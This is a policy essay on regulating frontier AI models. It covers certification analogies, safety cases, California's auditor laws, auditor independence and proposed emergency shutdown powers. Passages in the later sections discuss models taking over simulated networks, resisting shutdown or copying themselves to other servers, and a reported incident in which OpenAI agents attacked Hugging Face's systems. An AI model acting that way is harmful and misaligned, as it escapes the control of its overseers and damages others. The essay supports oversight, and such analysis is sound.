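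Drug law also shows why it matters what happens by default when a regulator fails to act. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not reject it as unsafe within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety. If an AI law approved models by default, an understaffed agency could pass models it had never examined, while refusal by default could hold up harmless models for months.

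### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation, which at the time had recorded two deaths since 2010, as evidence that certification works. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Even before then, this was the wrong record for judging certification, because it left out American-made aircraft flown by foreign airlines. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, whose design the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

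The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, which was false in both crashes.

The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test result and did not tell the agency. An international panel of aviation regulators had reported in 2019 that the FAA did not understand the software well enough to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development,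 and the FAA had received information about it in fragments. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and restricted what it may delegate on critical new systems.

An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to delegate for the same reason. Imagine that an early checkpoint of the example model took control of 20 networks in April, and that after the company retrained it, the model took control of only 2 in August. A company employee acting for the regulator might know about the April result and feel pressure to treat it as out of date. The regulator would need the raw records of every test, and notice of any substantial change to the model since its last review.

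Aviation also has a measure of safety that AI lacks. A failure that would destroy an airliner must have an estimated rate below about one per billion flight hours. Engineers estimate that rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those parts depend on one another. Boeing's safety analysis contained a bad assumption about pilots, but investigators could find and replace it. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so a regulator that copied aviation's procedure would still have no comparable figure to require.

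### Safety cases, as in nuclear power

British nuclear operators have to persuade the Office for Nuclear Regulation that a plant is safe. The regulator sets goals, the operator writes a safety case explaining how it will meet them, and the regulator can withhold permission for major steps such as construction. The operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

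The AI company would submit a first version, mostly about security, before training and the full case in August. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one kind of argument the company could use. The company would identify ways the model might cause serious cyber harm, choose tasks that stand in for them, and show that the model fails those tasks even when testers try hard to make it succeed.

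With 2 successes in 300, the company could no longer say that the model was incapable. It would have to rely on its safeguards and show how often they stopped skilled people trying to get around them. Developers of the most capable models are already in that position. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, so it could hardly argue that the model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

A safety case makes the developer explain why a test result is evidence about the real world. A regulator that writes tests or approves models can leave out that explanation. When it is written down, experts who doubt it can challenge it directly. The developer also has to do most of the work, which helps an agency with a small staff. But the agency still needs people skilled enough to find flaws in an argument that a rich company has paid experts to write.

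In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for dangers. People preparing a safety case for the tenth AI model in a series could easily become just as complacent if the first nine had caused no disaster. A regulator could guard against this by having a separate team write the best case against release.

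Nuclear regulators can also compare a safety case with numerical targets. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the British regulator's guidance sets a basic limit of one in 100,000 a year and an objective of one in ten million. Operators calculate their figures from physics and from records of how often pumps, valves and people fail. AI developers have no accepted method for calculating a comparable figure for their safety cases.

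Reactor designs change slowly enough for this kind of scrutiny. The regulator took about five years to assess the design under construction at Hinkley Point C in southwest England. An AI agency with two months would have to focus on the few claims most likely to be wrong and accept the rest from earlier safety cases, unless the new model gave it reason to reopen them.

### Public goals and private methods

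Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labor in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome and require developers to buy oversight from private regulators that it had licensed. The private regulators would choose the methods and compete to find better ones. The government would supervise them and could withdraw the license of any that failed to deliver the outcome.

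Our company would hire one of these private regulators before January, and the regulator would tell it which tests to run and what counted as passing. If the model finished all 30 networks by July, the private regulator could add harder ones within days, while a public agency might need months to amend a rule.

This design works best if the government can count the outcome. For example, it could judge private regulators of self-driving cars by crashes per million miles. Catastrophes are too rare to judge regulators this way. Suppose one private regulator's methods leave a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and another's leave a 0.2 percent chance. After ten years, the first would have an 82 percent chance of a clean record and the second a 98 percent chance, so the government would usually renew both licenses.

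To tell them apart earlier, the state would have to examine their methods or count less serious incidents. It would then need much of the technical knowledge that this design was supposed to make unnecessary.

### California's baseline standards

Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report by California's Government Operations Agency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the report to 16 November 2026. Newsom presented it in Washington two days later as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

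The report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which major developers would have to meet throughout training, development and release. Licensed independent verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures, keep assessing the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports. The state's standards would refer to national and international ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would cover only catastrophic risk, leaving out harms such as discrimination and job losses.

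California already has part of this system. A digest of SB 813 on CalMatters' legislative site describes verification organizations as bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods to use. The Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to arrange for these organizations to be selected and regulated, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. Under the November report's proposal, the state would also set a minimum, and the assessments would be compulsory.

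Legislators have also considered giving the state more of the technical work. A bill analyzed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have had a state commission write the assessment procedures and two levels of standards, with the minimum level covering existing legal requirements and the advanced level covering emerging best practices. That would make assessments more uniform, but the commission would have to rewrite its procedures whenever advances in models made a test inadequate.

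Many of the report's published endorsements, which the Governor's office collected in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), come from people who already wanted something like it. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, praised the report for combining minimum standards set by government with independent checks on compliance. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill for a state commission, called it "conceptually strong with concrete next steps" but expected disputes over logistics, timing and costs. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought it was excellent but noted that it left some important questions about the verification organizations to the legislature. Anthropic was more guarded, with its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, saying the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of independent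 evaluation, CalMatters reports.

Critics have objected more to state AI laws in general than to this report. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued for one consistent national standard and warned that differing state requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California could reduce that burden by adopting national or international standards where they exist, but few exist yet for dangerous-capability tests. The objection that SB 1047's requirements were premature would also apply to any baseline that named particular tests.

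The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a bill on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has called the report a starting point and promised "robust standards".

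Much would depend on how precisely the state wrote its baseline. Suppose it required "appropriate" tests of whether a model can take over a defended network, and the model in the example had a true success rate of 1 percent. A verification organization that made 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, while one that made ten would have only a 10 percent chance. Both could say they had applied the state's standard, so a developer in a hurry would have reason to choose the one that made fewer attempts.

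The state could prevent this without choosing the networks. It could set the number of attempts, the minimum effort testers must put into elicitation, how cheating is treated and the maximum success rate. It could also require every organization to use networks that the model had not seen in training. The organizations would still build and replace the networks, which go out of date faster than the rest of the test.

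## Can outside auditors be independent and competent enough?

California's new rules for AI auditors let a developer choose and pay its own auditor. In an Indian experiment, pollution auditors hired this way missed or hid most violations, and they became far more honest when somebody else chose and paid them. A state could make much of the same change. Finding enough competent auditors will take longer, because probably only a few hundred people outside the AI labs can test a frontier model well, and they depend on developers for access to the models.

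### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to have its model attempt a simulated cyberattack 300 times, and to tighten security if the model succeeds even once. A tester would run the attempts and count the successes, while an auditor would read the company's records to see whether it made all 300 attempts, reported them honestly and tightened security if any succeeded.

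Auditing whether a company kept its testing promises and testing whether its model is dangerous can produce opposite results. A company that promised only ten easy attempts could pass its audit with a dangerous model, and a company with a harmless model could fail because it skipped half its tests. The two jobs also require different people, since a tester of cyber capabilities has to be a good hacker, while an auditor has to know how to trace records and when to distrust them.

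State laws and bills require different checks. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits, while a Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. Anthropic has backed the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

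### How California recognizes auditors

Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential, "independent verification organization", and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency writes the criteria for the credential. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending organizations or ending their designation for reasons such as misleading reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

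The organization may take money from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents crude bribes, but a developer can still legally replace a strict assessor with a more lenient one the next year.

The law says little about what a competent assessment involves. Legislators considered creating a seven-member state commission to write assessment standards, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that no senator voted against the final version. Working groups will advise the agency instead, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies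 as well as safety experts. The companies' engineers know the subject best, but the standards will apply to their employers.

An earlier draft of the law, among the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made the conflict of interest much worse. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Certifiers would then have been selling legal protection, and developers would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient one. In the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

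AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of the model alone may not fit that definition, so a group that only measures a model's hacking ability might not have to register. The agency should decide before 2029 whether such tests count, or the people who produce the most important evidence could be exempt from the rules on independence.

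Those rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are fairly strict on paper:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a testing process it designed for the developer.
- It can't assign a person who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months.
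- The people doing the audit can't seek or accept a job with the developer while it is going on.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could apply for a job with the developer days after signing a favorable report. Because a few companies offer the best-paid jobs in the field, the hope of a later job may influence an auditor more than the fee does.

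Registration does not prove competence, because applicants don't take an examination. They state their certifications, name the standards they use and explain the basis for any claims about accuracy. The law requires auditors to assign people with the necessary skills, so the agency can act against an incompetent firm afterwards. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting requirements by following their own profession's rules, and if one breaks the law, the state accountancy board investigates. Although that board has long experience with financial audits, it has presumably never judged an audit of a model's tests.

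The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This is one of the law's best features, because readers can see whether the auditor examined the model or only a slide presentation. But the developer is the only party the auditor must give the report to. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, so an investigator could get them later, but the state won't automatically learn what the auditor found.

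The registry may also be expensive. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors had to cover all of that through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a non-profit with a dozen researchers.

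Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered agencies to move faster. The criteria for verification organizations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028, and key work on the registry is due by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order can't change the date in the statute, so unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029.

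CalMatters reports that the November 2026 recommendations would make assessments compulsory and let the state revoke the license of any verification organization that lost its independence or technical expertise. Regulators would also see the unredacted findings, which would close the gap in AB 1405. To limit conflicts of interest, the experts suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

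Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom wanted a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately, but that the decision will probably fall to Becerra. Becerra has promised to put independent verification into law.

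### What happened when Gujarat stopped plants choosing their auditors

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The state could disqualify an auditor for false reports, but this threat had little effect.

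Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of roughly equal size. Plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers changed several things at once:

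- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings soon afterwards, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

The researchers also took their own readings at control plants. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

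Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked at plants in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the problem at the control plants was the auditors' incentives. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state.

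This is unusually strong evidence, because random assignment of the plants rules out most other explanations. But the experiment can't show which of the changes caused the improvement. A regulator that copied only the random assignment of auditors, because it costs least, might get much less of the benefit.

AI test results are also harder to check than smokestack readings. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and standard equipment for measuring them, so an engineer could show that a reading was false by taking another. Two honest AI testers could get different results because one used a better scaffold or a larger budget. An auditor who wanted to please a developer could therefore put little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities and truthfully report the low score.

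Back-checking could still work if the state set the test method and the developer kept the exact model that was tested. Suppose an assessor reports no successes in 300 attempts, and the state repeats a fifth of them, or 60. If the model's true success rate is 5 percent, the state has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, which would be a good reason to investigate. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent. The 60 attempts could use 6 billion tokens at AISI's limit, so the state would need computing power as well as staff. The November recommendations include a surcharge on developers' audit fees to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service that might provide some of that computing power.

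The small number of leading AI developers, perhaps half a dozen, is a further difficulty. An assessor who offends one of them may lose a large part of its possible work, whereas no single plant mattered much to an auditor when there were hundreds.

### What inspectors found in financial audits

Publicly traded American companies also choose and pay their auditors, but regulators supervise those auditors far more heavily than in Gujarat. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from selling it other services. The law that created the Board banned auditors from selling many such services to companies they audit, made the lead partner on each audit rotate every five years, and gave the Board power to inspect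 and punish audit firms.

The Board still found many bad audits. In 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26 and 20 percent. The Board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, these auditors were licensed professionals working to detailed standards that their field had developed over decades, and AI auditors have no comparable standards yet.

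KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then went back over some of the work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI regulator that checks assessors' work would have to keep secret which assessments it plans to examine, and limit how soon its staff could go to work for the firms they had inspected.

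This record supports inspecting auditors, because nobody would have known about most of these failures without inspections. It also suggests that a credential and a list of ethical duties, which is most of what California has so far, won't be enough.

### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November, OpenAI named four organizations whose staff would become "embedded assessors": METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for deception and similar behavior, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

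Some of the four will work on preventing unwanted behavior and others on catching it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report. Between them, they will have access to some internal models, training processes and employees. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that each assessor's access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to NPR, Apollo's assessors can speak to employees on an approved list, but if anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

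Employees whom OpenAI hasn't already chosen as contacts are therefore the least able to talk privately about a worry. That matters because OpenAI failed to act on what one of its own teams had noticed weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor might have raised the alarm if they could read the team's messages or take a call from a team member, but probably not if they saw only the models and the official test results.

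OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

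Some limits on assessors' access are reasonable. Every outsider who can see how a company trains its models is another person a spy could steal the method from, and private messages contain much that has nothing to do with safety. These concerns justify vetting the assessors and binding them to secrecy, but they don't justify letting OpenAI choose which employees the assessors meet.

OpenAI also damaged confidence in the program by firing three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. The published terms support him on this point, even if he holds a grudge about being fired, since no ordinary employee needs approval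 to talk to a colleague.

Anthropic also said in September that it would bring evaluators inside the company. Its June proposal for legislation, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, described what an evaluator should get.

| | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Anthropic's proposal for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Some internal models | The developer's most capable models |
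| Documents | Some training processes; no internal messages | Unredacted risk report and system cards |
| Employees | Some, mostly from an approved list | Reasonable answers to relevant questions |
| Publication | After OpenAI removes confidential information | A public review, with few limits beyond confidentiality |
| Subject | Each organization's own assignment | Whether the developer's claims about catastrophic risk hold up |

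Anthropic's version is stronger on publication. The evaluator would have to say publicly whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions and whether the developer had redacted anything important, and it could criticize the developer's conduct during the review. The version is weaker at finding risks the company missed, because the evaluator starts from the company's own risk report, while an assessor working inside the company might notice others. The comparison also slightly favors Anthropic's version because a proposal doesn't need approval from a company's lawyers.

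In either case, the company can withdraw access that it grants by invitation. In a September order, California asked experts to consider requiring frontier developers to host a designated verification organization on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). A legal right of access would let an assessor refuse terms like Apollo's without losing the work.

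### Pressure that doesn't come from fees

Rif Saurous, who works at the auditor METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reports.

The remark is revealing because METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. A group that studies frontier models needs access to them before release, and only a few companies can provide it. This pressure would remain even if a central fund paid assessors. Guaranteed access would remove it, as would a rule that a developer can't refuse an assessor because of what it published last time.

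Critics also accuse evaluators of the opposite bias. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. Its donors have funded a good deal of AI safety research, including Apollo's launch in 2023. In March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute because they feared his links to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. The government still appointed Christiano, who had founded the research center that METR later split off from.

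One of two complaints about outside auditors is that they will exaggerate what they find if they took up the work because they fear AI. The record of the main groups doesn't support this very well. METR, for example, has published results that a group trying to cause alarm would be unlikely to publish. It concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and its best-known experiment of 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, though the programmers had expected to be faster.

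The other complaint, that the movement is too close to Anthropic, has more substance. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest grant-maker, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has a more direct tie, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. A judge and OpenAI's users would want to know about that investment, though it doesn't show that Goodfire would treat OpenAI unfairly.

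AB 1405 could be awkward to apply here because it bars auditors with any "interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A developer could try to use that wording to exclude every critic who has taken money from a donor worried about AI, which would leave only auditors whose main income comes from the industry. It would be better to make auditors publish their funding and investments, limit the ban to direct ties with the developer or its competitors, and repeat enough of the auditors' work to catch bias in either direction.

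### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). It would accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opted in to support the auditors' work. It would also assign auditors to jobs, so a developer that disliked a report could no longer hire a different auditor in response.

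This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, apart from the back-checks. Its weak point is that companies would choose whether to pay, so a careless developer could stay out to save money even if careful ones joined for the sake of their reputations. A state could avoid this by making the assessments compulsory, as California's experts recommended. The proposal would have federal agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the audits themselves, because it argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed the agencies to more partisan influence. But an administration that wanted to protect or punish a particular company could still pressure whoever ran the clearinghouse.

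Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, sends examiners into the firms, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

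An AI version of FINRA could pay salaries that a state agency can't, and its examiners would learn from seeing several laboratories. It could also act quickly when a test became outdated. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can easily dominate it, whereas an AI body might have only six important members. If two of them paid half its budget, its examiners would have reason to avoid upsetting them. FINRA has also missed serious fraud. In 2009, a committee it appointed found that its examiners had received warnings for years about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud but hadn't pursued them properly.

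| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers who repeated a fifth of the readings |
| California's current laws | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The Government Operations Agency, which can investigate complaints |
| November 2026 recommendations | Possibly state officials | The developer | The state, which could revoke a license |
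| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| Industry body like FINRA | The body sends its own examiners | Member companies | A government agency |

Only the Gujarat system included routine back-checks, and California could add them to any of the others. Without them, a state that assigns auditors removes the reward for leniency but has no regular way to discover careless work. Under state assignment, an official could also send a weak auditor to a favored company. Drawing auditors at random from a list of qualified organizations would prevent that, if the list is long enough.

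### How many competent evaluators are there?

Several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" when opposing an audit bill. They were describing auditors of every kind of AI system, but the description was close to accurate for frontier models.

Perhaps 15 private organizations worldwide run serious tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities or misbehavior, each with roughly 10 to 30 technical staff, or 150 to 450 people in total. Government institutes add more, and AISI alone had over 100 technical staff in 2025, but they have their own work to do. These figures are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

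Demand for auditors depends on what the law requires. Suppose six developers each need a full assessment every four months, the interval in the Massachusetts bill. Suppose also that each assessment covers four areas (cyber, biology, loss of control and automated AI research), and that each area takes five specialists eight weeks. The 18 assessments a year would then take 2,880 person-weeks, or about 63 people working full time. The existing organizations could supply that many people if they gave up much of their research.

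The shortage appears when the work is divided by specialty. Developers often release models within weeks of each other. If four of them needed assessments in the same two months, the state would have to find 20 biology specialists at once who understood both virology and language models. AB 1405's 12-month rule would exclude some who had recently worked for the developer. If only three organizations could do the biology tests and one had a conflict of interest, only two would be left for a random draw. The state would also hesitate to revoke the license of an organization that did poor work, because few newcomers would be ready to replace it.

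Funding can increase the number of evaluators, but not quickly. Anthropic's June proposal included government or pooled funding for new evaluators, and regular compulsory assessments would give them a reason to hire. Until there are enough evaluators, a state could require full assessments only in cybersecurity, which has the most testers and the most mature methods, and have the few biology specialists check the developer's weakest claims. It could immediately begin audits of whether developers keep their promises, since experienced auditors from other industries could learn to do much of that work.

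## On what evidence could a regulator stop a model?

A test result showing that a model is dangerous would not be enough to stop it under either of the main shutdown powers proposed in late 2026. California's experts and Anthropic each designed a power for emergencies, so officials would have to show that a catastrophe was close or, in California, that people were losing control of the model. SB 1047 would have required less evidence, because it would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", even if nobody expected the harm soon.

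### Who could give the order

California's November report proposes letting officials act first and defend the decision in court afterwards, according to UA.News. A judge would make that decision under SB 1047 and under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed in 2024) | California report (November 2026) | Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) |
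|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unreasonable risk that the model will cause or materially enable critical harm | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Who decides | A state judge, if the Attorney General asks | State officials | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
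| Evidence | More likely than not at trial; less for a temporary order | "Compelling evidence" | Probably the usual rules for federal injunctions |
| Challenge | Appeal to a higher state court | The order takes effect at once, but the developer can ask a court to suspend it | Appeal to a higher federal court |

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have asked for a temporary order before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if the government will probably win and the law it is enforcing provides for injunctions. A developer could have answered that a delay would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge would then have weighed that harm against the harm to the public.

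"Compelling evidence" is harder to interpret. American courts are used to "more likely than not" and to the stricter "clear and convincing", and "compelling" sounds closer to the second. If legislators wrote "credible" instead, one engineer's believable warning might be enough to stop a model.

The state would normally step in only if a developer couldn't or wouldn't contain an imminent danger, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Newsom's office calls this power a "kill switch", but Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the report describes several layers of intervention. Developers would prepare with their cloud providers to halt training, disable autonomous agents or restrict access, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent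 bodies would regularly check that a model could not resist these measures or copy parts of itself to other servers. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

Anthropic's draft would let fewer people stop a model, and on narrower grounds. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce could not halt a model by itself and that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell Commerce about any imminent risk of the listed kinds.

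The California report also proposes letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, so officials could at least track the amount. But nobody has shown how much is dangerous, and because the proposal has little to do with emergencies, a cap would need some justification other than an imminent threat.

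### A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten

A regulator might face a company that plans to release a model in two weeks. With its safeguards off, the model took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 runs. It stayed inside the test environment, and nobody has been hurt. With only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent.

The Attorney General could have used SB 1047's power, but he would have needed more than this result. An ordinary company's network isn't critical infrastructure, so an expert would have had to explain why the model could also attack a power grid or a water system. The Attorney General would also have needed results with the safeguards on, since the public would use that version, and evidence that criminals couldn't do as much with existing models. A judge who found the case plausible but incomplete might have delayed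 the release for more testing.

Under the California report, officials could not stop the model on this evidence. The model did what its testers told it to do, so they had not lost control of it, and no attack was imminent. The state might be able to act before anyone was hurt if a gang stole a copy and officials found the gang's plans to attack hospitals, or if the model broke out of the test environment during one of the runs and the company could not contain it. But the state would have to start with something like cutting the model's internet connection if that would be enough.

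Anthropic's draft would not cover the test result either, and Commerce would have to quantify the danger. If each successful break-in cost the victim $5 million on average, it would take 200 of them to cause $1 billion in damage. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would need about 670 attempts, though given the uncertainty in the test, the number could be as low as 310 or as high as 2,900. Commerce would need evidence that somebody was about to attack on that scale. If the bill followed SB 53, which counts only the damage from a single incident, the judge would also have to treat the 200 break-ins as one event. Commerce could instead point to one target whose loss would cost $1 billion, but such a target is likely to be better defended than the simulated network.

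The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the two newer proposals differ. While OpenAI's agents were inside another company's systems, California could have made a good case that humans had lost control of them. Commerce would have had to predict that the agents would do far more damage than they already had. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, none of the recent AI incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

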